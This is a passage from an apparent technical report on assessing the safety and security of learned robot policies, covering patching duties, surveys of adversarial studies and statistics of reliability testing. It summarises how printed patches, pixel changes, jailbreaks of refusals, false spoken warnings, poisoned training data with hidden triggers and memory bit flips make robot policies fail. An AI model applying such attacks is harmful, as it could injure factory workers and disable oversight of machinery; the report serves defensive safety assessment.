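A manufacturer has to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It normally has to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. A factory that trains a VLA only for its own use doesn't place the VLA on the market, so these duties would fall on its suppliers.

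It is unclear whether a model's weakness to printed patches counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines the term broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, these provisions could make almost any VLA difficult to sell. But a vulnerability is exploitable under the Act only if it can be used in practical operating conditions, so a manufacturer could argue that weakness to a patch that works only from one angle in a laboratory does not qualify. That argument would be much weaker after a successful attack in a real factory.

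### Security patches and assessed software

Security updates conflict with functional safety because each one changes software already assessed for safety. If the integrator installs an update at once, the assessment may no longer apply, but waiting gives attackers time to use a flaw that is now public. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 calls software updates a "significant undertaking" where functional safety is involved, and recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.

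Small companies will find continuous security maintenance hardest. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), a safety specialist at the automation company predicts that small and medium-sized robot suppliers will not be able to do it themselves and will have to buy it in. KEBA has an interest in that prediction because it sells a platform for this work, but the maintenance is a real expense.

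A security update that the manufacturer planned for is not a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. The Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates to be separate from new features where technically feasible, which keeps the impact analysis small. Its preamble also exempts industrial products from automatic updates that could interfere with operations.

In the example cell, the zones make most of the conflict manageable. The safety controller runs little software and needs no outside connection to stop the arm. Suppose its maker discloses a flaw and needs twelve weeks to correct the firmware and have it assessed. The integrator can close the affected conduit until then, and the scanner stop will keep working. Once the new firmware is in place, a technician compares the checksum of the settings with the approved value and repeats the stop tests.

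The VLA's computer is harder to isolate and needs updates more often, because it runs an operating system, graphics drivers and many software libraries. No safety function depends on it, so updates don't trigger a functional safety assessment. They can still change the arm's behaviour, because a new graphics driver may alter the policy's output even if θ stays the same. The version number of a frozen policy should therefore cover the driver and libraries as well as θ and *z*.

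A replay test can show whether an update affects the policy's outputs. The integrator runs the policy on 36,000 recorded images, an hour of production, before and after the update and compares the outputs. If they match bit for bit, the earlier tests very probably still apply. Otherwise, the integrator treats the result as a new policy version and repeats the trial run. Because the policy is retrained every three weeks, routine updates can go in with the next version, and only urgent ones need a separate test.

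A software update cannot remove a policy's weakness to a printed patch. The nearest equivalent is retraining the policy with images of that patch, but the new version must then be tested and remains vulnerable to new patterns. Until it is ready, the quickest remedy is to remove the box carrying the patch.

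## What has adversarial testing of robot policies found?

Researchers who search for inputs that defeat a learned policy usually find some, and a few attacks have made a policy fail every time. There is much less evidence that such attacks would injure anyone. Of the seven main studies from 2025 and 2026, only one checks a robot's motion against limits from a robot safety standard, and none includes a working safety function such as the scanner stop in the example cell.

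An adversarial test searches for inputs or situations in which a policy fails, whereas an ordinary test samples typical ones. The tests vary different things:

| What the test varies | Example | What an attacker would need in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Tiny changes to the whole image | Access to the images between the camera and the VLA |
| Objects in view | A printed patch | A place in front of the camera |
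| Instructions | A reworded command or a false warning | The operator panel, or a microphone if the robot has one |
| Training data | Demonstrations that plant a hidden response to a trigger (a backdoor) | Access to the data before training |
| Hardware | Flipped bits in the memory that holds θ | A program on the VLA's computer |
| The physical scene | A heavier part, a slippery surface or dimmer light | Nothing, because these changes also happen by themselves |

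Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the policy's parameters, a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial access.

### How a worst-case search works

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, write the search as an optimisation problem. With δ for the change to the camera image, it becomes:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to Φ(π(*o* + δ, *l*; θ)) ∉ *S*

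Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, Φ gives the state of the robot and its surroundings after the action, and *S* is the set of safe states. The solution is the smallest change to the image that leads to an unsafe state.

A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the policy's output. The calculation is much like the one used in training, except that the policy's parameters θ stay fixed and the image changes.

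Tiny changes to a camera image can make a policy fail because their effects can add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness step moves the arm's target by 0.0001 mm. If each number goes up or down one step at random, the effects mostly cancel and the target typically moves about 0.04 mm. If every change moves the target in the same direction, it moves 15 mm. Real networks don't add up effects this simply, but the example shows why a policy can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

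### Pixel changes and ISO/TS 15066

The choice of *S* determines what a test measures. Huang and colleagues based theirs on ISO/TS 15066. They tested two small policies, Baku and ACT, on a simulated seven-axis arm in nine scenarios, with 20 runs per scenario. The attacker had white-box access and could alter every image. Averaged over three scenarios each, the violation rates were:

| Class | What counts as a violation | Baku | ACT |
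|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The gripper comes too close to a person while it holds a dangerous tool | 83% | 60% |
| Dangerous | The arm or an object moves too fast, or the gripper opens too early | 60% | 43% |
| Risky | The robot touches an object it should avoid | 53% | 47% |

For both policies together, this gives 72%, 52% and 50%. The paper's introduction gives 52% for critical violations and 67% for dangerous ones, which doesn't match its detailed results. The limits are also simpler than those in the standard. Huang and colleagues compare the distance to a person with a fixed threshold, whereas the standard's protective separation distance depends on how fast the person and the arm are moving.

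The success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10% when the attacker knew less about the policy and had to prepare the changes on a substitute model. Baku was easier to attack than ACT, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the way each policy scales its actions. That is plausible, but the policies also differ in other ways.

Huang and colleagues applied the attack to recorded images, then replayed the resulting motions on a real arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 runs, the arm turned towards and approached a nearby person. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and the replay doesn't show that the attack would work on live images.

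### Printed patches

The first patch attacks on a VLA date from 2024. They targeted OpenVLA, a public model, and assumed that the attacker could use images from the entire run to design the patch. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these attacks on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated handling tasks. OpenVLA failed in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the attack, but another VLA, SpatialVLA, failed in 39% to 55%. Only one of the attacks was compatible with a third VLA, π0-fast, which failed in 25% of runs.

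These figures include tasks that the policy would have failed anyway. On the longest tasks, SpatialVLA failed in 83% of runs under one of the patch attacks. The versions of SpatialVLA that Li and colleagues trained for their backdoor experiments failed in 77% to 86% of runs on the same tasks with no trigger present, so the patch may have made no difference on those tasks.

The physical test has the same problem. On a real Franka arm, π0-fast failed in 42.5% of trials with a printed patch in the scene, but a backdoored π0-fast failed in 40% of trials on that arm without an attack.

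Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, with a more realistic attacker, in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their grey-box attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 images of a run and must then choose one patch that stays in place. They ran 1,000 simulated trials on each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The patch made OpenVLA fail in an average of 81% of runs when the attacker had 30 images and 59% when it had ten. Hume, a VLA with a different architecture, failed in 84% of runs when the attacker had 30 images.

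The example VLA takes ten actions a second, so collecting 30 images would take three seconds. Calculating the patch took about 50 seconds on a fast graphics processor, and the attacker would still have to print it. In a cell with a one-minute cycle, the patch would therefore have to work on a later cycle than the one the attacker watched.

Wang and colleagues also printed a patch 18 cm square and mounted it facing the camera above a real arm that OpenVLA controlled. They ran 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without:

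| Task | Successes without the patch | Successes with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 36 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 29 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

This is the strongest physical result among the main studies, because the comparison without the patch shows how many of the failures the patch caused. However, the policy was not very reliable even without the patch, and a failed task could mean anything from a missed grasp to a collision.

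### Harmful commands and false warnings

Some models that control robots can refuse a request. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can get around these refusals. They used 590 images, each with one harmful and one harmless request. The model had to answer "okay" or "deny", and no robot moved during the test.

The main target was a preview version of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model that interprets scenes and instructions for robots. Without an attack, it refused 88% of the harmful requests and accepted 98% of the harmless ones. Under four published attacks, it refused 59% of the harmful requests on average. The most effective attack got the model to accept between 29% and 99% of the harmful requests, depending on which collection the images came from.

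Only six of the benchmark's 18 categories of harm involve collisions, excessive force, unsafe motion or trapping. The others include theft, hateful conduct and misuse of data, which are outside functional safety. Limiting the robot to a fixed set of assessed instructions would also remove most of this problem.

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied an attacker who tries to stop a robot by playing a short false warning near its microphone. The model that chooses the robot's actions receives the warning as text, and the attacker needs no access to the model. Steinberg and Gal tested four vision-language models in simulated household scenes, using still images and the text of the warning.

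When the models had instructions to trust what they heard, the five most effective phrases halted the robot in 68% of trials on average. Repeating a warning did not reliably help the attacker, but combining different warnings did. Three different warnings halted Gemini 3 Flash in 98% of trials, compared with 80% for the same warning three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. Averaged over all the models and prompts, a warning about a spill on the floor, which the camera could check, worked in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for one about an overheating motor, which no camera could rule out.

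False warnings mainly reduce production for a fixed arm, but they are also a safety problem for a two-legged robot, which may fall when it stops.

### Backdoors in the training data

A backdoored policy behaves normally until a trigger appears. *BadVLA* (2025) showed that a single visual trigger could disrupt a VLA across many tasks without affecting its performance when the trigger was absent. Li and colleagues instead trained policies to respond to a trigger with a specific motion chosen by the attacker.

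The attack altered 4% of the demonstrations, which would be about 100 of 2,535 recordings in a dataset the size of the one from the Siemens factory in Erlangen. The trigger combined an object in the scene with a word in the instruction. In simulation, it produced the attacker's chosen motion in 75% of runs with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA and 48% with π0-fast.

On the real Franka arm, the trigger produced the chosen motion in 50% of trials, close to the simulated rate for the same model. An older backdoor that makes the gripper open did much worse outside simulation. With a visual trigger, it worked on π0-fast in 94% of simulated runs and 20% of physical ones.

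Backdoors are especially hard to find by ordinary testing. The backdoored OpenVLA completed 88% of its tasks when no trigger was present, so a factory could run it for months without seeing the triggered behaviour. Pixel and patch searches start from a known scene and look for a change that makes the policy fail, but to find this backdoor a tester would have to guess both the object and the word that trigger it.

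### Flipped bits in memory

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the model's parameters θ in the computer's memory and left its inputs unaltered. A program can sometimes flip bits that belong to another program by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells. A digital signature on θ does not protect against this, because the stored file is unchanged.

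Their white-box attacker chooses the bits that most affect the robot's actions. In simulation, one to five flips reduced OpenVLA's success to zero on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 30 to 50 trials per group. Policies that refine their actions from noise were more resistant and needed about 100 to 300 flips. On a real six-axis arm, Gao and colleagues imitated the effect of 100 flips in software:

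| Condition | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|
| No flips | 14 of 20 |
| 100 flips chosen at random | 16 of 20 |
| 100 flips chosen by the attacker | 0 of 20 |

The random bit flips are relevant to functional safety because ordinary memory faults are random hardware failures. In simulation, even 300 random flips lowered OpenVLA's success rate on one group of tasks only from 88% to 80%. This tolerance depends on the number format. These policies stored their parameters as 8-bit integers, which limits how far one flip can change a value. In a 16-bit floating-point format, ten or more random flips produced invalid numbers, though conventional software can detect those and stop the arm.

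*FlipVLA* (2026) combines this kind of attack with the previous one by planting a backdoor through bit flips alone.

### Searching the physical scene

A policy can also fail because a part is heavier than usual or, as Cowling found in lighting tests, because the light has changed. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) cites work in which policies that had completed over 90% of LIBERO tasks completed almost none after changes such as moving the objects or rewording the instruction.

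ROBOGATE itself is a method for finding the conditions under which a robot starts to fail. Kim, who works for the company behind it, describes two stages of simulated pick-and-place runs:

1. The first stage spreads 20,000 runs evenly across the possible conditions, half with a Franka arm and half with a UR5e. For the Franka arm, there are eight, including the object's mass, size and friction and the number of obstacles. The software divides each continuous range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once, so that no part of the range goes untested.
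2. The software then divides each range into ten wider bins and keeps those in which the robot succeeded in 30% to 70% of runs.
3. The second stage runs 10,000 more trials with the Franka arm, only where the selected bins overlap. Nearly a third of these use slippery objects of at least half a kilogram.
4. Finally, the software fits a formula for the probability of success and finds the line where it equals 50%.

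Extra test runs are more useful in the middle range of success rates, because a robot that succeeds 99% or 1% of the time produces the same result in almost every run.

| Runs | Number | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franka, first stage | 10,000 | 66.7% |
| UR5e, first stage | 10,000 | 25.7% |
| Franka, second stage | 10,000 | 36.2% |

For the Franka arm, the 50% line in terms of friction μ and mass *m* in kilograms is:

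μ = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

The friction coefficient must be at least 0.43 for the arm to succeed half the time with a 0.1 kg object. For a 1 kg object, the formula gives 0.82, although the paper reports 0.62.

All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation. On the example arm, at 60 cycles an hour, they would take 500 hours.

The second stage added less than its design suggests. Kim's score for how well the fitted model separates failures from successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.754 to 0.780. But the second model also had twice as much data, and Kim does not compare it with a model fitted using another 10,000 evenly spread runs instead. The failure rates also do not predict how often an arm would fail in a factory, because the tests deliberately include many conditions that are rare in factories.

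The 30,000 runs tested a scripted controller, not a learned policy. Kim tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs), two of them versions of the same model, on only 68 fixed scenarios. All seven failed every scenario, while a scripted controller completed them all. One of the VLAs had succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a group of LIBERO tasks in a different simulator.

Kim concludes that benchmark scores don't predict whether a policy is ready for industry. The gap does show that a score in one simulator may mean little in another. But the policies also failed under the easiest conditions, which could have been caused by a mismatch in the camera view or in how the software converted their outputs into motion. A scripted controller's success doesn't rule out this explanation, because the controller doesn't need to interpret camera images or use the same conversion.

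### Adaptive stress testing

ROBOGATE fixes the conditions at the start of each run. Adaptive stress testing, which Kim describes as effective for self-driving cars, instead searches for a sequence of events that leads to failure. A second learning program chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error, and earns a reward for causing a failure through likely disturbances.

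The search looks for the failing sequence with the largest product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where *p*ₜ is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*, given what has happened so far. Suppose the example arm drops a part after a sequence of three small disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten. That sequence has a probability of one in a thousand. If the arm also drops the part after a single jolt with a probability of one in a million, the search should select the three small disturbances, even though the jolt is the simpler explanation.

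This method suits safety engineers better than a search for the smallest change to an image, because it finds failures that might actually happen. It still needs realistic probabilities, which are difficult to supply for a new robot cell.

### Task failures and safety violations

Most of the studies count failed tasks, but policies with the same failure rate can behave very differently. In Kim's tests, a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 missed the object in all 68 scenarios without hitting anything. SmolVLA also failed all 68, but had 66 collisions. Huang and colleagues point out that an attack can also make a robot break a safety limit while still completing its task.

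| Study | What counts as a failure or a successful attack | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A broken limit on distance, speed or contact | 10 replayed runs |
| Wang and colleagues | A failed task | 200 |
| Yeke and colleagues | An accepted harmful request | None |
| Steinberg and Gal | A halted or stalled robot | None |
| Li and colleagues | A failed task, an inactive arm or the attacker's chosen motion | 200 |
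| Gao and colleagues | A failed task | 60 |
| Kim | A failed task, including any collision | None |

A safety function would change some of these results more than others. In the example cell, the scanner would stop an arm that carried a knife towards a person in the scanned zone, but it would not prevent the arm from dropping a part.

It is also hard to say how well the simulated results carry over to real robots. One of the backdoors in Li and colleagues' tests worked about as well on the real arm as in simulation, while another nearly stopped working. Liu, Chen and colleagues note in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) that an attack's success depends on details such as the camera angle, the lighting and the position of objects. So an attack's failure in one robot cell is only weak evidence that it would fail in the next cell.

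### What the defences cost

Several of the studies also tested defences. The jailbreak figures below are averages over the four attacks and all 590 images:

| Defence | Attack success without and with the defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing or blurring the image, against patches | 81%, then 79% or 80% | Not reported |
| Adding noise to the image, against a backdoor | 75%, then 76% | Not reported |
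| A language model that screens instructions, against a backdoor | 75%, then 55% | Not reported |
| A protective text before each instruction, against a backdoor | 75%, then 0% | The policy completes no tasks at all |
| A prompt to distrust all audio, against false warnings | 68%, then 12% | Response to real hazards falls below 7% |
| Two defences against harmful commands | 41%, then 34% or 35% | None found |

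Attack success alone is a poor measure of a defence. Given the protective text, Li and colleagues' policy stopped obeying the trigger because it stopped doing anything useful. It may have failed this way because it had never seen such a text in training.

Ignoring audio has a more dangerous drawback, because a person who shouts a real warning gets no response either. It also failed to keep some robots working. Qwen3-VL, one of the four models, halted in only 10% of trials with this prompt but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings instead of continuing its task. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying who is speaking before the text reaches the model, or handling emergencies outside the model altogether. The example cell already handles emergencies outside the model with its scanner and emergency-stop button.

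Neither of the two defences against harmful commands appears to reduce acceptance of harmless requests, but that result needs some caution. With one of them, RoboGuard, the model accepted every harmless request, while the undefended model accepted 94%. Adding a filter should not make a model accept more requests, so the defended and undefended systems probably differed in some other way.

Protection against bit flips looks more promising. Gao and colleagues found that the most damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers. With 3.1% of its parameters protected, a policy of a type that otherwise failed after a few flips still succeeded in 60% of trials after 100 flips. They let the attacker choose new bits from the unprotected parameters, which is a fairer test than repeating the old attack. Error-correcting memory or regular checksums could provide this protection without changing the policy's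 output, so the main drawbacks should be extra hardware and computing time.

None of the seven studies reports what happens when developers retrain a policy on the failures found, although adversarial training is the first countermeasure that TR 5469 lists. Kim recommends adversarial training but doesn't test it, so whether it would worsen the policy's other behaviour is unknown.

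## What do adversarial test results prove in a safety assessment?

Adversarial tests can prove that a policy sometimes fails, but not how often it will fail in use. An assessor who needs a failure rate has to get it from ordinary testing, with the same mix of situations as in use.

### How many hours a failure rate requires

At a constant failure rate λ, the probability of a failure-free test of *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To claim a rate below λ with confidence *C*, the tester makes the test long enough that a function with rate λ would pass only with probability 1 − *C*. Solving e^(−λ*t*) = 1 − *C* gives:

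*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ per hour, a test must run for about 3/λ hours without a failure, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. At 99% confidence, it must run for 4.6/λ hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the time required at 95% confidence rises to 4.7/λ hours.

| Claimed limit (per hour) | Failure-free hours at 95% | One robot, non-stop | 1,000 cells, 6,000 hours a year each |
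|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours of running each |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 18 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 5 years |

A trial run of the example cell falls far short of these figures. After 1,000 cycles without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.3% per cycle. At 60 cycles an hour, that is 0.18 per hour, or 180,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

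Butler and Finelli made this argument for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that even 10,000 copies on test would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. They call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ per hour moderate. PL d falls in the moderate range, so testing at that level is very expensive but may be feasible with a large fleet.

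Retraining removes much of the fleet's advantage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. The count of hours therefore starts again with each retraining. If a factory group retrains its VLA every three weeks, each version runs for about 346 hours in each cell. A thousand cells then accumulate 346,000 hours per version, which supports a limit of 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at best.

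Simulation can supply hours much faster. On one workstation, Kim's simulated runs went about 36 times faster than the example arm could perform them. At that speed, 100 workstations could simulate three million hours in about five weeks, although a VLA would need more computing than Kim's scripted controller. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that as computing gets cheaper, the main doubt shifts from the number of tests to whether the test environment and the oracle (the software or person that decides whether each test passed) are trustworthy.

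Even real operating hours count as evidence only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, examine Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which applies this kind of arithmetic to software with a record of past use. They report that many developers want to just "put in the numbers", but successive runs must first behave like independent trials with a constant failure probability, the tester must detect every failure, and future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones. They insist that the distributions be "identical" rather than "similar". In one of their examples, a particular input combination switches on a program's maintenance mode. Years of failure-free records without that combination are not evidence of how the program will behave for a customer whose equipment occasionally sends it.

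Independence is also a problem in the example cell because oily parts tend to arrive together. Testing 60 parts from one box may be closer to running one test than 60 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that more additional testing is needed after consecutive failures than after the same number of failures spread out.

### What prior evidence can add

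The calculation so far leaves out everything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior belief about the failure rate and then update it with the test results.

Without strong prior evidence, this changes little. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing in advance and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability of another *t* hours without a failure is then *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), so the system has an even chance of running as long again. For the example cell, 1,000 clean cycles take 16.7 hours, so the probability of running for a 6,000-hour year without a failure is 0.3%.

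Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version that needs only a partial prior belief, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many different prior beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After a clean test, the worst case puts all the belief on two rates, the goal ε and the claimed limit λ, because these are the hardest to tell apart. Converted from miles of driving to hours, the confidence that the rate is below λ is then at least:

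θe^(−ε*t*) / (θe^(−ε*t*) + (1 − θ)e^(−λ*t*))

For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a goal ten times stricter, reaching 95% takes:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

The 95% in the classical calculation means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas in the Bayesian calculation it is the probability that the tested system is better than the limit.

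A strong prior belief can therefore reduce the testing by almost three quarters compared with the classical three million hours, but the assessor has to justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify in the usual way. In the example cell, such evidence supports high confidence in the scanner stop, but it doesn't support a claim about the VLA's own errors, where the assessor most needs help.

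Test evidence from one setting gives weaker support for a safety claim in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that moves to a less demanding context, where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new context, confidence in the safety claim was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old context raised it to only 89.9%.

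An operator can also start with a more limited safety claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the evidence for certifying an aircraft type need only cover a small fleet for its first six months. Failure-free operation in those months then supports the next six months with more aircraft. A factory could likewise start with ten robot cells, provided it did not change the policy while the evidence accumulated.

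### What a counterexample proves

An adversarial test addresses a different kind of claim, such as "no object in the camera's view can make the arm exceed 1 m/s". One counterexample refutes a universal claim like this, however many ordinary cycles went well. For example, a printed patch that makes the arm move at 1.4 m/s disproves the claim, provided that the patch could really appear in the cell, the result is repeatable and the measurement is right.

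A successful adversarial test refutes only the claim that it addressed. Wang and colleagues' printed patch disproves any claim that OpenVLA does its task regardless of what is in view, but it doesn't show that a robot cell using OpenVLA would injure anyone.

The number of counterexamples also doesn't measure how unreliable a policy is, because some faults very rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A team could remove a hundred such faults and leave the system's reliability almost unchanged.

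*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) compares directed testing, which looks for faults, with operational testing, which samples ordinary use, and shows that neither is always better at making a vehicle safer. Suppose the example VLA has one fault, which affects one part in 10,000. A thousand ordinary cycles have about a 10% chance of revealing it. A tester who suspects oily parts may find it within minutes, but one who spends a thousand tests on lighting and camera angles may never find it.

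### What a failed search proves

A search that finds nothing shows only that this method, with this budget and level of access, found no failure from these starting points. Its steps cannot be counted as test time *t* in the formula *t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ, because an optimiser does not sample inputs as they occur in use. Once the search gets stuck, further steps add no evidence.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the attacker's access to the policy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the pixel attack on one policy worked far less often when the attacker had only a substitute model. A manufacturer that tested only with a substitute model could report a policy as fairly robust even though someone with its parameters could defeat it half the time.

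Random search is a partial exception. If a tester draws 3,000 patterns at random from a defined set and none works, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the set works. This bound is useful for labels and reflections that turn up by chance, but it means little against an attacker, who needs only one working pattern and will not choose at random.

A search that finds no weaknesses is more informative if the tester has checked how well it reveals faults, which TR 5469 calls the capability of virtual tests. For example, a tester could plant 20 known weaknesses in copies of the policy and count how many the search finds. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the real policy has a weakness of this kind. If the search found 18 of the planted weaknesses, then finding none in the real policy reduces that chance to 9%. If it found only 4, the chance is still 44%. The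 calculation assumes that real weaknesses are about as hard to find as planted ones, which is difficult to confirm.

### Recovering a failure rate

The failure rate in an adversarial test depends mainly on which conditions the tester chose. Kim's scripted controller, for example, failed nearly twice as often when the software spread the test conditions evenly as when it concentrated them around the boundary between success and failure.

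Kim also proposes a deployment gate that, among other criteria, requires a policy to have no collisions. A policy with no collisions in Kim's 68 scenarios could still collide in up to 4.3% of runs, at 95% confidence. That limit is valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of factory conditions, but they are a fixed list.

Importance sampling can turn a deliberately unrepresentative test into a rate. The tester chooses difficult conditions more often than they occur in use, then gives each result a weight to compensate:

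failure probability ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *f*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tests, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if test *i* failed and 0 otherwise. The probability of condition *x*ᵢ is *p*(*x*ᵢ) in production and *q*(*x*ᵢ) in the test.

Suppose one part in 10,000 has a film of oil, and the VLA mishandles some of those parts. The tester runs 1,000 cycles with oil on half of the parts:

| | Share in production | Share in test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
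|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oily parts | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 100 of 500 | 0.02 |
| Dry parts | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 10%. The weighted estimate is 0.02 / 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per part, which is one failure in about 830 hours. An ordinary test of the same length would have had a 90% chance of including no oily parts. If conditions change, the tester can recalculate the weights without running another cycle. For example, if a new supplier oils every part, the new weights give a failure rate of 20% per part.

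The estimate covers only the failures that oil causes. The 500 cycles with dry parts had no failures, but this is still consistent with a failure probability of up to 0.6% per part, or 0.36 failures per hour, which is 300 times the estimate. Importance sampling is efficient for rare conditions that the tester already suspects, but it does not help with unsuspected failures in ordinary conditions.

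The method also requires knowing both probabilities. Delivery records might give the share of oily parts, but nobody records how often a particular pattern of pixel changes occurs. An optimiser that moves from one promising input to the next also has no obvious *q*. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues notes that the method needs a test distribution that the tester knows or can approximate. *q* must also be above zero wherever failures can happen, because a condition that never appears in the test contributes nothing to the estimate.

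Tests run in a simulator measure the failure rate in simulation. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the simulator against a limited number of real tests and requiring the real and simulated failure rates to agree within a stated tolerance. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points, the simulator fails because the true difference could be larger than that at 95% confidence. An improved simulator passes, and 50,000 further runs put the simulated near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

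That narrow range applies to the failure rate in the simulator. The tolerance of two percentage points is more than half of the estimate, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The comparison is even harder for dangerous failures, because 500 real tests will normally contain none, and a simulator that never produces one would match them perfectly. The paper acknowledges this problem and argues that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and its development.

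### What formal verification proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. For a neural network, the usual aim is a safe radius, which is a distance *r* around one particular input *o* such that every input within *r* gives an acceptable output:

π(*o*′) is acceptable for every *o*′ with ‖*o*′ − *o*‖ ≤ *r*

The largest *r* for which this holds is the maximum safe radius. If a tester finds a bad output at a distance of 3, the maximum safe radius is below 3. If a verifier proves that there are none within a distance of 1, it is at least 1. A failed attack sets neither an upper nor a lower limit.

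The simplest verifiers pass a range of values through the network instead of a single image. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), and the output is their sum. Each unit lies between 0 and 0.2, so the verifier concludes that the output is at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, because only one unit can be above zero at a time. If the limit were 0.3, the verifier would fail to prove that the output stays within it, even though it does.

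Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If *x*₁ is the larger input, the second unit is zero and the output is at most 0.2. The same reasoning applies when the other input is larger. But each additional unit can double the number of cases. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds and split only where necessary, which helps greatly but does not remove the growth.

By the mid-2020s, such verifiers could handle image classifiers with up to roughly a hundred million parameters, but only for very small changes to the image. A VLA often has billions of parameters, and each of its actions changes the next image. Even if a verifier could handle a network that large, a proof about one image would not cover a whole cycle.

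Randomised smoothing avoids the size limit by treating the network as a black box. Suppose the camera network from the alternative design, which detects people and triggers the stop, examines 1,000 copies of an image with random noise added to each, and the majority decides. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation σ and a probability *P* that a noisy copy gives the majority answer, the certified radius is:

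*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*P*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If all 1,000 copies give the answer "person", *P* is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.62.

This is a small distance for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values, each can change by less than half a brightness step out of 255. If it is spread evenly over a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, each value in the patch can change by less than two steps, and a printed patch changes them far more than that. Other certificates cover patches, but each applies only to the kind and size of change that its designer chose. The majority vote also takes a lot of computation, since processing ten images a second would require 10,000 evaluations a second. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the original network.

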